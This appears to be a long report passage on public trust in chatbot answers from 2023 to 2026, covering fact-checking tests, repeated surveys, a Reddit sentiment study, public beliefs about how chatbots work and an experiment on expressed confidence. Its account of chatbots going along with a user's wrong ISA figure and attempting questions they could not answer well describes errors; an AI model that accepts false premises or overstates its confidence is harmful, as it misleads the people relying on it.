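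Chatbots' outdated facts were still a problem in 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of those questions. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods about sensitive subjects. But some gave old figures as current ones, or described a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. In a few cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent, so people who asked it the same question on different days could have formed different beliefs about both the subject and the chatbot.

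Chatbots also made mistakes when the best source was not in English. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, collected 12,600 answers about recent news from six chatbots. One question was about India's share of the world's merchant sailors, which a BBC Hindi article put at 7%. A chatbot found an English-language page that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. An English-speaking user who checked that answer would probably have found the same page.

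Chatbots have also not become much better at declining questions they can't answer. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports a 2026 test by the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, in which the models gave many correct answers but attempted every question, including those they could not answer properly. The test included ChatGPT-4o, which was old by then, so newer models may do better.

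Chatbots can also accept a user's mistake. The consumer organisation Which? asked chatbots about investing a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a tax-free savings account, although the real limit is £20,000. TechRound reported that neither ChatGPT nor Copilot corrected the figure, and that following their advice could have led the saver to break the tax rules. Overall, Which? gave Google's AI summaries 70%, ChatGPT 64% and Meta AI 55%. About half of AI users told Which? that they trusted the information to a great or reasonable extent, according to DIGIT. These figures can't show a calibration gap, because Which? did not ask people how likely they thought an answer was to be right.

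Whether it is unwise to rely on a chatbot depends partly on how well people would do without one. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the American broadcaster NPR, compares chatbots with search engines. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral question and a misleading one about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines. They counted a page of search results as a failure if all the relevant links uncritically repeated the false story.

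The chatbots corrected the false stories about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than the search results did. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise. AI summaries did worse than both the chatbots and ordinary search results. Google's summaries corrected most of the false stories they dealt with, while Microsoft Bing's failed to correct most of them.

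Some failures were partial. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it. The answer did include a caveat that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph, where readers who stopped early would have missed it.

Chatbots also corrected three-quarters of the false claims in NewsGuard's test of July 2025. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (August 2026) found that ten Western chatbots failed to correct 24% of false claims that favoured China, which is almost the same result. Seven Chinese chatbots failed on 53%, mainly because they often declined to answer. These tests used different claims and different chatbots, but they give no sign of much progress against deliberate falsehoods in that year. OpenAI's figures for ordinary conversations show clear progress, so chatbots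 seem to have improved more on everyday questions than on questions designed to trick them.

The companies dispute many of these results. Google told NPR that the questions were "rare" and not typical of normal use. When Full Fact tested chatbots through the interface for software developers, OpenAI and Google objected that consumers would have had a different experience. These are reasonable objections to treating the results as everyday error rates, but a user who asks about a false story still needs a correct answer.

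Publicity may also improve the tested answers without improving the rest. After NPR contacted Microsoft, the questions that the company's summaries had got wrong no longer produced a summary. Anyone who later tried one of the published examples would have thought the summaries were more reliable than they were.

### What Reddit users wrote

Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) studied how opinions changed over the same years in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, using 230,576 posts from 39 Reddit forums. The posts date from November 2022 to June 2025 and concern generative AI, mostly chatbots and the models behind them.

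The researchers recruited people through Prolific to label 2,690 posts as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither. Five people labelled each post, and the researchers kept the 2,227 posts on which at least three agreed. All five agreed on only a quarter of those. The researchers then used GPT-5.1, an LLM, to label the full collection. In a test against the human labels, it recognised trust and distrust well but was much less reliable on neutral posts and missed most posts that expressed both.

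By these labels, 31% of posts expressed trust, 26% distrust, 1% both and 41% neither. Trust stayed modestly ahead throughout the period. But among the posts that people had labelled by hand, 44% expressed distrust and 36% trust. Those posts may not have been typical, partly because the researchers had discarded the ones that the labellers disagreed about. Even so, this reversal makes the five-point lead weak evidence that Reddit users trusted AI more than they distrusted it.

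"Trust" in this study also covers much more than the belief that answers are accurate. One example of trust is a post by a user who enjoyed having ChatGPT explain technical subjects as if to a medieval noble. An example of distrust is a complaint that GPT-4 was slow and kept failing with an error message.

The researchers also labelled the grounds for trust or distrust, and two of these labels relate more directly to accuracy. They found "reliability", which they define as accuracy and consistency, in 48,011 posts and "unreliability" in 56,257, so complaints outnumbered praise on this narrower subject. The difference may not be meaningful, because the researchers chose the best-performing model separately for each label, and one model may have applied its label more freely than the other.

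Discussion increased around major model releases, and opinion shifted too. Trust rose in mid-2023, after the release of GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, and distrust jumped around OpenAI's developer conference in November 2023. The cause of the jump is hard to determine from monthly figures, because OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, less than two weeks after the conference and soon reinstated him.

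None of this shows what the general public believed. People who join a forum about AI are unusually interested in it, and Reddit's users are younger than average and more involved with technology. A startling success or failure is also more likely to prompt a post than an ordinary correct answer. The study counts posts, not people, so a few very active users can strongly influence the results. Membership also changes, so some of the shifts may reflect different people posting rather than people changing their minds.

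### Little evidence that errors changed opinion

There is little evidence that these publicised errors changed public beliefs. Pessianzadeh and colleagues found that most Reddit posts expressing trust or distrust were based on the writer's own use of AI, and few on what the writer had read or heard elsewhere. In the Dutch panel of 2023, the tone of news coverage likewise had no detectable effect on expectations of ChatGPT. But Reddit users who write about AI tend to have used it a lot, and people who have never used a chatbot may depend more on the news.

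The polls don't show an obvious effect either. Quinnipiac's measure of trust in AI information barely changed between April 2025 and March 2026. The GPT-4o withdrawal, NewsGuard's report of a near doubling in false claims and the broadcasters' study were all publicized during that period or shortly before it. They may have lowered trust slightly while good experiences with better chatbots raised it.

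In a BBC survey that the EBU cites, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors, though they may not trust the chatbot less. But respondents were predicting their reaction to a hypothetical error, and people often misjudge how they will react. A better test would be to survey the same people before and after a widely reported error and compare those who heard about it with those who did not.

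## Trust in chatbot answers in repeated surveys, 2023 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, the share of people using a chatbot or similar AI tool every week nearly tripled across six countries. Trust in the answers is harder to track because few pollsters have asked the same question about accuracy more than once. Pollsters who repeated the question in the United States found either no change or a rise in trust. Other published figures seem to show much larger shifts, mostly because they compare different questions or different groups of people.

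### The growth in use

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at Oxford University, runs an annual survey in which the polling company YouGov questions about 2,000 people online in each country. The first survey, in May 2024, covered Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. The institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers those six countries plus Australia, Finland and Norway. The table gives averages for the original six.

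| In the past week, respondents had used generative AI | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any purpose | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| To get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| To answer factual questions | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| To get advice | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| To get news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

YouGov carried out the second round in June and July 2025. The third ran from 14 August to 28 September 2026, according to fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a summary on a research notes website. Daily use grew even faster than weekly use, from 7% to 16% and then 28%.

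These respondents had volunteered to take surveys online. According to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), such samples contain too few people who are rarely online and too many who are well educated, so they may overstate how many people use chatbots. The US results can be compared with those of Pew, which recruits its panel from randomly chosen addresses. In the Reuters Institute's surveys, weekly use in the US rose from 31% to 36% and then to 49%. In February 2026, between the last two rounds, Gottfried and colleagues found that 34% of Americans used chatbots at least several times a week and another 15% used them less often. Some of that 15% must use one about once a week, so Pew's figure for weekly use would fall between 34% and 49%, which agrees fairly well with the Reuters Institute's results.

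Pew has tracked use of ChatGPT for longer than use of chatbots in general. The share of US adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in July 2023 to 23% in early 2024 and 34% in early 2025. In February 2026, 44% said they used it, but Pew had changed the wording by then, as it had for chatbots in general. The change does not affect the near doubling between 2023 and 2025.

Who uses chatbots has also changed. In August 2024, American men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to have used one. By February 2026 that gap had almost closed, and people in their thirties and forties had caught up with younger adults. This makes it risky to compare trust among users across years, even when the survey question stays the same.

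Trust among chatbot users can fall even when nobody changes their mind, because new users may trust the answers less than earlier users do. Suppose that 18% of adults use chatbots and 80% of them trust the answers. Another 33% of adults then start using chatbots, and 60% of them trust the answers. Trust among users falls from 80% to 67%, while the share of all adults who use chatbots and trust them rises from 14% to 34%. A newspaper could accurately report either a fall or a rise in trust, depending on which measure it used.

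### Trust in the Reuters Institute's surveys

In 2025, the Reuters Institute asked people whether they trusted particular chatbots. On average, 29% of all respondents trusted ChatGPT, 18% trusted Google's Gemini, 12% trusted Microsoft's Copilot, and 12% trusted Meta AI.

These figures look low partly because many people had no opinion or had never heard of the product. The institute also published the share who trusted each product minus the share who distrusted it. For ChatGPT the difference was +12 points, so about 17% distrusted it. Of the people who either trusted or distrusted ChatGPT, more than six in ten trusted it. The difference was −4 points for Meta AI and positive for Gemini and Copilot.

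People trusted ChatGPT less than the news in every country surveyed except Argentina, but this may partly reflect unfamiliarity with ChatGPT. Nearly everyone has some experience of the news. In mid-2025, only 22% of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past week, and between a fifth and a third in each country had not heard of it.

The 2025 survey also asked about the AI answers that search engines show. About 54% of respondents had seen one in the past week. Of those people, half trusted the answers and between a quarter and a third were neutral. About 27% of all respondents had therefore seen these answers and trusted them, close to the 29% who trusted ChatGPT.

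The 2026 figures for trust look much higher. Felix Simon, who co-wrote the institute's reports, summarised them in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026). Among people who had used AI to answer factual questions, 75% trusted the answers, as did 76% of those who had used it for advice and 72% of those who had used it for news. Only small minorities said they distrusted the answers.

These figures do not show that trust rose from 50% to 75% in a year, because they describe different groups. A search engine shows an AI answer to anyone who types in a suitable question, including people who would rather not have one. The 75% figure comes from people who had chosen to ask an AI tool a factual question. Anyone who had tried this a few times and found the answers poor would probably have stopped, and so would no longer be in the group.

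That group is also fairly small. In the six original countries, 18% of respondents had used AI for factual questions in the past week. If three-quarters of them trusted the answers, about one in seven adults both used AI this way and trusted it. The rest include people who distrust AI and people who trust it but had no factual question to ask that week. Simon notes that many people have no clear or strong view on whether AI output is trustworthy.

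### Trusting an answer and preferring its source

The 2026 survey also asked why people used AI. The most common reason, chosen by 64%, was getting an answer faster and more easily, and 56% liked being able to converse with the software. Only 21% said AI gave them more reliable information than other sources did.

The 21% is consistent with the 75% who trusted AI's factual answers, because the two questions were different. The 75% figure concerns whether an answer is good enough to believe, and the 21% figure concerns whether AI is better than the alternatives. Someone who asks a chatbot when the post office closes, to save time, may believe the answer and still think the post office's own website is at least as reliable. That person would count towards the 75% but not the 21%.

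Simon concludes that trust is not the main reason people use these systems. That seems right about what attracts people, but they probably also need a minimum of trust before they will use a chatbot for information, because a fast answer is of little use if they expect it to be wrong.

Convenience may also affect what people mean when they say they trust an answer. In 2025, the Reuters Institute asked respondents to explain in their own words why they trusted or distrusted AI search answers, and many who trusted them mentioned speed. One wrote that the answer was fast, saved time and was "usually close to what I'm looking for". This person seems to have judged the answers useful and roughly right, which is a weaker belief than expecting every detail to be correct. Others said they trusted the answers less on health and politics, or only where they could verify them.

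The surveys give good evidence that most people who choose AI for information are satisfied with its accuracy, but they do not show how often these people expect errors. Someone who answers "somewhat trust" could expect one answer in fifty to be wrong, or one in five.

### Trust in news from chatbots

A separate survey by the same institute, covering dozens of countries, produced much lower figures. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (June 2026) reports that only 20% of respondents trusted news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted most news most of the time. Among chatbot users, 44% trusted the news chatbots provide, compared with 17% of non-users.

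"Users" here almost certainly means people who get news from chatbots, a much smaller group than all chatbot users. The overall figure of 20% is so close to the 17% for non-users that users can make up only about a tenth of the sample. That matches the 10% who had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7% a year earlier.

Two surveys by one institute in the same year asked people who used AI for news whether they trusted it, and 44% said yes in one and 72% in the other. The surveys were several months apart and covered different countries, with the later one covering nine, mostly rich democracies. But the difference in wording probably matters more. The higher figure is for trust in the answers respondents had received themselves, while the lower one is for trust in news from chatbots in general. A person can think that chatbots often get the news wrong and still be satisfied with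 the answers they have received.

The results also varied widely by region, with most of the growth in using chatbots for news coming from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette reported that this use was not rising in the UK or the US. Countries where people had more trust in news from chatbots also tended to have more people using them for news, and this relationship was stronger than the equivalent one for social media. The institute suggests that trust matters more for chatbots because people choose to get news from them, whereas they often come across news on social media by accident.

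### The American questions about accuracy

Pollsters have repeated few questions about accuracy with the same wording. Quinnipiac repeated one, and the share of Americans who said they trusted AI information most or almost all of the time barely changed between April 2025 and March 2026.

AP-NORC's finding that confidence has risen since 2024 is consistent with Quinnipiac's results, because AP-NORC's comparison begins earlier and some of the rise may have come before Quinnipiac's first poll. Quinnipiac's headline figure, the share of people who trust AI most of the time, also would not change if a tenth of the public moved from trusting AI "hardly ever" to trusting it "only some of the time".

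Quinnipiac's result is evidence against the idea that people trust chatbots as soon as they try them. According to Pew, ChatGPT alone gained users equal to roughly a tenth of US adults between early 2025 and early 2026, though the change of wording makes the exact number uncertain. If most of these new users had come to trust AI most of the time, and nobody else had lost trust, Quinnipiac's figure should have risen by several points. Either many new users remained cautious, or losses of trust among other people offset the gains among new users.

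In February 2026, Pew asked the 51% of adults who did not use chatbots how much each of five possible reasons for not using them mattered. The most common major reasons were a lack of interest (60%) and worries about personal data (54%). "I don't trust them to give accurate information" came third, with 45% calling it a major reason and 30% a minor one. Not knowing how to use a chatbot came fourth, at 29%.

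About 23% of all adults avoided chatbots and gave accuracy as a major reason. This probably overstates how many people avoid them because of accuracy alone, since someone with no interest in chatbots might agree with several reasons on a list without having thought much about chatbot errors.

Pew's result is for a single date, and comparing it with a later one could mislead. About 20% of non-users said they were at least somewhat likely to start using a chatbot within a year. If they all did, and none of them had given accuracy as a major reason for not using chatbots, the share of remaining non-users who gave that reason would rise from 45% to 56% without anyone changing their mind. An article could mistake this change in the group's membership for growing distrust.

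### A British sample with many chatbot users

In a December 2025 Oxford survey by Enock and Margetts, about two-thirds of British adults trusted chatbot information at least somewhat on each topic. Yet in a mid-2025 Reuters Institute survey of six countries, the UK was the only one where more people distrusted ChatGPT than trusted it.

Part of this difference comes from the answer scales. On Enock and Margetts's four-point scale, a respondent with mild doubts could easily have chosen "somewhat". The Reuters Institute counted people without an opinion separately from those who trusted a chatbot. Enock and Margetts also asked about the accuracy of information, while a question about trusting ChatGPT by name may make respondents think of its owner, OpenAI, or worry about privacy.

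The sample probably explains some of the rest. About 93% of the Oxford respondents had used an LLM, compared with 58% of the national population. If people who have never used an LLM trust the answers less, a sample with so few of them will overstate trust.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Take 66% as a typical result, and suppose that only 30% of people who had never used an LLM trusted its information. For the whole sample to average 66%, about 69% of the users must have trusted it. In a population where 58% are users, the average would then be:

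(0.58 × 69%) + (0.42 × 30%) ≈ 52%

Under these assumptions, the survey would overstate national trust by about 14 points. If 50% of people who had never used an LLM trusted LLMs, the overstatement would be about six points, and if they trusted LLMs as much as users did, there would be none. The Reuters Institute's results on news suggest that the gap in trust between users and non-users is large, but they concern a different kind of trust.

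Adjusting for use would not remove every source of error. People who take paid surveys on Prolific spend a lot of time online, and even those who have never tried an LLM may be more comfortable with new technology than other non-users. Matching the sample to the national population by age, gender and region does not correct for this. The survey is still good evidence that large majorities of British LLM users trust LLMs to some degree, and that this trust varies little between topics as different as health and elections.

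### Why a gloomy view of AI is different from distrust of its answers

Far more Americans expect AI to harm society than to benefit it, and Gottfried and colleagues found that in February 2026, 63% thought it was advancing too quickly. These opinions do not by themselves show that people are losing trust in chatbot answers.

One reason for doubt is that most people do not think of chatbots first when they hear "AI". Pew asked respondents to name the first type of AI that came to mind, and 29% mentioned chatbots. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, 7% mentioned images and videos, and the rest gave answers as varied as driverless cars, scams and social media. Answers to a question about AI's effect on society therefore reflect opinions on all of these.

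The age differences are also hard to explain if gloom about AI comes mainly from distrust of chatbots:

| Age | Use chatbots | Expect AI to harm society | Expect it to benefit society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 14% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 17% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 18% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 15% |

The youngest adults were the most pessimistic about society and the most likely to use chatbots. Distrust of chatbot answers is unlikely to explain their pessimism, because younger adults trusted AI search answers slightly more than older people did in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey. They may have more reason to worry about jobs, since they have most of their working lives ahead of them.

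In the Pew survey, 58% of chatbot users said that chatbots made them better informed, and 10% said that chatbots made them less informed. Those who felt better informed probably didn't expect the answers to be wrong.

The Reuters Institute found a similar split between personal and social effects in 2025. In four of the six countries surveyed, more people expected generative AI to make their own lives better than worse. For society, pessimists clearly outnumbered optimists in three countries, including the US. Optimists outnumbered pessimists on the use of AI by search engines, healthcare and science, but the reverse was true for news media, governments and especially politicians. According to fg-zettelkasten, the 2026 report attributes such pessimism mainly to a belief that these institutions are dishonest. Some voters, for example, may worry that AI works well enough to help politicians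 mislead people.

Public attitudes toward AI have also not clearly become more negative. Pew's figures on AI's effect on society cover only February 2026, so they can't show a trend. People gave largely the same answers in 2025 as in 2024 when the Reuters Institute asked about AI's effect on their own lives and on society. The share of people comfortable with news made entirely by AI stayed at 12% between 2025 and 2026, while weekly use of AI kept rising quickly.

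Pew found that the share of respondents with not too much or no confidence in the US government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62% in August 2024 to 67% in February 2026. It rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats but fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans, with independents counted under the party they lean towards. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, which probably explains much of these opposite shifts. A change in the quality of chatbot answers seems unlikely to have caused them.

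Attitudes to AI in society are probably related to attitudes to chatbot answers. In 2026, the Reuters Institute found a wide gap in optimism between people who used AI intensively and those who never used it. But even if the two attitudes are related, they may not change together over time.

The table below sorts the main results by direction. Only the AP-NORC and Quinnipiac rows under "Rising" and "Flat" track trust in the accuracy of AI information over time.

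| Direction | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Weekly use of generative AI, six countries (Reuters Institute) | 18% in 2024, 34% in 2025, 51% in 2026 |
| Rising | Use of ChatGPT, US (Pew) | 18% in 2023, 34% in 2025; 44% in 2026 with new wording |
| Rising | Use of any chatbot, US (Pew) | 33% in 2024, 49% in 2026; wording changed, so the size of the rise is uncertain |
| Rising | Confidence in AI-generated information, US (AP-NORC) | Higher in 2026 than in 2024 |
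| Flat | Trust in AI information most or almost all of the time, US (Quinnipiac) | 22% in April 2025, 21% in March 2026 |
| Flat | Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, US (Pew) | 59% in 2024 and 2026 |
| Flat | Comfort with news made entirely by AI (Reuters Institute) | 12% in 2025 and 2026 |
| Falling | Confidence in the government to regulate AI, US (Pew) | Share with little or none up from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2026 |
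| Not comparable | Trust in AI search answers in 2025 and in AI's factual answers in 2026 (Reuters Institute) | 50% of people who saw the search answers; 75% of people who chose to use AI for facts |
| Not comparable | Trust in AI for news among its users, two surveys in 2026 (Reuters Institute) | 44% for news from chatbots in general; 72% for answers people had received |
| Not comparable | Trust in chatbots in the UK, 2025 (Reuters Institute; Enock and Margetts) | More distrust than trust in ChatGPT; 63–70% trusted chatbot information at least somewhat |

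## What people think a chatbot does and which errors they expect

In 2023, the lawyer Steven Schwartz told a judge that he had thought ChatGPT was "like a super search engine", and many people still believed this two years later. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what a chatbot does when it answers a question. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post that re-analyses their data, 45% thought the chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human writes each answer. Only 28% correctly answered that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned.

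Regular chatbot users did no better, with 27% choosing the right answer and 44% choosing the database. One reason may be that using a chatbot reveals little about how it works. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chat window presents a reply as finished text, although the model has to run again for every word or piece of a word it adds.

Frequent users did do better than non-users on a separate question about how AI learns to write. Overall, 39% knew that it learns from huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers write rules for it. At least 11% of adults therefore knew what an LLM learns from but were wrong about how it answers. Someone could hold both beliefs by imagining that an AI stores what it reads on the web and retrieves it later.

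Lessons don't always correct these beliefs. Lincroft and colleagues cite an experiment in which interactive lessons improved people's understanding of three other topics, but test scores on LLMs fell. Scores also fell among people who had no lesson, so the lessons may not have caused the drop. In another study they cite, people who used an interactive display of a working LLM understood it better than people who read blog posts or watched videos.

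### A comparison with 2023

In May 2023, Sidoti and Vogels asked 5,101 US adults a similar question as part of a quiz, reported in *What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech* (2023). The table shows their answers, taken from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 127 Internet Topline* (2023), alongside those from the Searchlight poll.

| How a chatbot answers | Pew, May 2023 | Searchlight, August 2025 |
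|---|---|---|
| Uses learned word patterns (correct) | 32% | 28% |
| Searches the internet (Pew) or a database (Searchlight) | 9% | 45% |
| Uses prewritten responses | 4% | 21% |
| Rearranges keywords at random | 3% | Not an option |
| A human writes the answer | Not an option | 6% |
| Not sure | 53% | Apparently not an option |

These figures can't show whether understanding improved. More than half of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", while Searchlight's apparently had to pick an explanation. If Pew's unsure respondents had guessed evenly among the four explanations, about 45% of the whole sample would have been right, far more than Searchlight's 28%. But unsure people rarely guess evenly, and looking something up in a database may attract more guesses because it is a familiar idea. Searchlight also described the correct process as "guessing", which may have put off people who find chatbots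 useful.

Pew found that 49% of college graduates knew how LLMs produce answers, compared with 17% of people who had not studied beyond high school. The share was 45% among adults under 30, three times as high as among those aged 65 and over.

In interviews from the same period for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), researchers asked 19 people, most of whom used a chatbot at least weekly, to draw how it worked. Some participants treated it as a kind of magic and others as a "super searcher". Only people with technical backgrounds described it as a system that strings likely words together.

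In *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (2023), people used a chatbot alongside an ordinary search engine, and several assumed the chatbot was summarising the search results. Interviewees in *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024) described ChatGPT as a tool that scrapes the internet but also makes predictions. People with mixed beliefs like these have to pick one when they answer a multiple-choice question.

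Some people also think chatbots have something like a mind. Rainie's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025) reported that 49% of American LLM users considered the models smarter than themselves. In September 2025, Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* found that 37% of respondents believed their main AI assistant probably or definitely had intentions, while 47% believed it did not. That survey had only 353 respondents, so either of its figures could be off by about seven points.

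### Which errors people would expect

None of these polls asked people which errors they expected from a chatbot, but their beliefs about how it works suggest some likely answers:

| Someone who thinks a chatbot… | would expect… | but could miss… |
|---|---|---|
| looks answers up in a database | missing or outdated entries | invented facts and sources |
| follows a script | stiff or irrelevant replies | a specific, fluent answer that is false |
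| searches the web and summarises it | mistakes copied from poor websites | claims that the linked pages don't contain |
| predicts words | invented details | mistakes copied faithfully from a bad source |
| thinks like a person | bias, ignorance or lies | false statements with no motive behind them |

The belief that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database is the most likely to mislead people about hallucinations. A library catalogue can lack a book, but it doesn't make one up. Schwartz reasoned this way when he could not find the invented ruling. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, one participant explained why they did not check ChatGPT's answers: "I trust that the information was taken from valid Google sources".

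The blog post on the Searchlight data suggests that people who think chatbots look up answers in a database will trust them too much. That is plausible, but the post doesn't compare these people's trust with that of other respondents. Some people who hold this belief may think the database is full of mistakes.

People who think of a chatbot as a person can also misread its errors. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how people react to nonsensical answers. Experienced users and those with a background in computer science treated the answers as errors and carried on, while novices thought the model was acting of its own accord, which unsettled them and made them afraid of AI in general. But a chatbot can invent an answer without acting of its own accord. *New sources of inaccuracy* argues that hallucinations can arise without anyone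 intending to deceive.

### How web search made the lookup belief partly true

Pew's 2023 quiz counted it as wrong to say that ChatGPT searches the internet and summarises the top results. By 2026, this fairly described many chatbot answers and the AI summaries in search engines. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) asked six chatbots about current news, which an LLM cannot learn from older training text. Lincroft and colleagues had to specify a chatbot that could not search the web when they tested people's understanding of an invented court case.

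When a chatbot searches the web, the software finds some pages and adds text from them to the user's question. The LLM still predicts its answer word by word instead of retrieving it like a database, so it can add a claim that none of the pages contains.

People who know only that LLMs invent things could now misjudge some errors too. Google's summary that recommended glue on pizza repeated a joke from a forum, so someone who thought chatbots look up their answers would have explained that error better. Users may find it hard to know which errors to expect because the same chatbot may search for one answer and write the next from what it learned in training. Many people use LLMs as if they always search. In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025), 68% of American users said they used them to find facts quickly, like a search engine.

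### How many people know that chatbots make things up

People can know that chatbots invent facts without understanding word prediction. In the Searchlight poll, 51% correctly said what it means for an AI to hallucinate, while 21% thought it means that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% thought it means that too many questions have overwhelmed the AI. Only 28% knew how a chatbot answers, so at least 23% of adults knew about the errors without knowing the process.

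The 51% who answered correctly probably include some people who guessed. If a quarter of the people who did not know the term guessed correctly, only about 35% knew it. Chatbot users did no better than non-users, with 49% answering correctly compared with 52%.

The figure was much lower in a poll of 1,021 US adults by the public relations firm Bospar. Only 23% identified a confident wrong answer as a hallucination, according to CMOtech US. Another 26% blamed bad data, and 30% blamed coding errors or a filtering rule. But these respondents accepted that the chatbot could be wrong and disagreed only about the cause. Bad data is sometimes the cause, as the pizza recipe shows.

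It is therefore hard to say whether awareness has grown since 2023. In October of that year, 52% of Americans told YouGov that chatbots were likely to produce false information about the news. That is close to Searchlight's 51%, but expecting false information is different from knowing what "hallucination" means. The number of people who know the term has almost certainly risen since 2022, when few people outside computer science used it this way. Gottfried and colleagues also found that the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in February 2026, although people can hear a lot about AI without understanding its errors.

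### People who knew about hallucinations

Between December 2024 and January 2025, Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and let them answer many of the questions in their own words. Of the 187 who had used an LLM, 82% knew about hallucinations. About 68% had noticed one, 18% had not, and 14% were unsure. Knowing about hallucinations and noticing them are probably both less common in the general population, because the researchers recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email.

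Of those who had noticed a hallucination, 58% recognised it mainly by the poor quality of the answer, which they described as inconsistent, obviously wrong or contrary to common sense. A false date in a well-written paragraph has none of these features, so their experience would not have helped them much to notice one.

About half of the participants said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% said their trust had fallen slightly, and 31% described a significant loss. Part of this loss happened during the survey, which included an example of a hallucination. One participant, who had apparently not known about the problem, wrote that the example made them doubt every previous AI answer. The researchers did not question anyone again, so the reaction may not have lasted. But it suggests that seeing an error can affect some people much more than news stories about chatbot mistakes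 seem to have affected the public.

Participants' accounts of their own checking were less consistent. In all, 38% said they always verified what an LLM told them, 51% that they did so in some situations, and 11% that they never did. But some who said they always verified also admitted relying uncritically on LLM-written summaries.

The researchers suggest that time pressure and task complexity may explain such contradictions. Summaries are also unusually inconvenient to check, because checking one properly means reading the original text, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Users may also not see a summary as a factual answer, since they supplied the facts, but the LLM can still leave out an important point or add a false one.

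One participant had asked ChatGPT to summarise many texts and became worried only after seeing the example in the survey. Another used it only to shorten or rearrange their own writing. That is much safer, because people who know what they meant to write can easily see whether the new version is right.

### An experiment on how readers judge answers

Surveys rely on people noticing and remembering errors. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people judge answers they can't check, in experiments with 301 American participants and answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

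The researchers first measured each model's confidence in its answers. For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability the model assigned to each of the four answer letters. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and recorded the probability of "true". They then chose 350 multiple-choice questions for each of the two older models and 336 trivia questions for the newer one, with confidence levels ranging from low to high. The models answered 50–63% of these questions correctly.

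Participants estimated the chance that the model's answer to a question was right. They saw the question and the model's explanation of its answer, but not its internal confidence. For example, one multiple-choice question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "velocity" and explained that joined objects move together.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and were much worse than the models' internal probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not detectably better at judging answers about it. This was a weak test, though, because few real experts may have taken part. The median participant expected to get only 30–45% of the questions right, depending on the subject.

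The researchers suggest two possible reasons why the models' wording conveyed so little of their uncertainty. The first is that human raters prefer convincing answers. The second is that an LLM states its answer first and then generates an explanation to fit it, whether or not the answer is right.

#### What changed readers' confidence

In the second experiment, 179 other people read rewritten explanations that began with a phrase such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The explanations also came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long versions typically had 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest had about nine words and gave no reasons.

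The wording strongly affected readers' confidence, which was highest for answers that began "I am sure" and lowest for those that began "I am not sure". The long explanations raised confidence more than the shorter ones, but they didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones any better than a nine-word statement did.

The researchers had not matched the wording to the model's real confidence. In one version of the cart question, for example, "I am sure" appeared above a wrong answer and "I am not sure" above a right one. Participants followed the wording anyway, so an LLM that expresses confidence in wrong answers could easily mislead them.

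Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording did match the model's internal confidence, which they divided into low, medium and high. For low-confidence questions, they kept only the judgements of people who had read "I am not sure", and they did the same with the matching wording for the other two levels. In the remaining judgements, readers' confidence was much closer to the models' accuracy, and readers were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

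This result comes from selecting existing data, and nobody in the experiment used a chatbot that worked this way. In real use, people might learn to rely on such phrases or stop noticing them. The method also requires a useful measure of the model's confidence, and researchers disagree about how well models can identify their own wrong answers.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions. They could see that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to replace it with a better one. Outside an experiment, a person who reads "I am not sure" can look the answer up or ask someone else, so the wording might help more. Several participants in Ryser and colleagues' study asked for a similar feature, a score showing how likely an answer was to be right.

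### Links as a sign of accuracy

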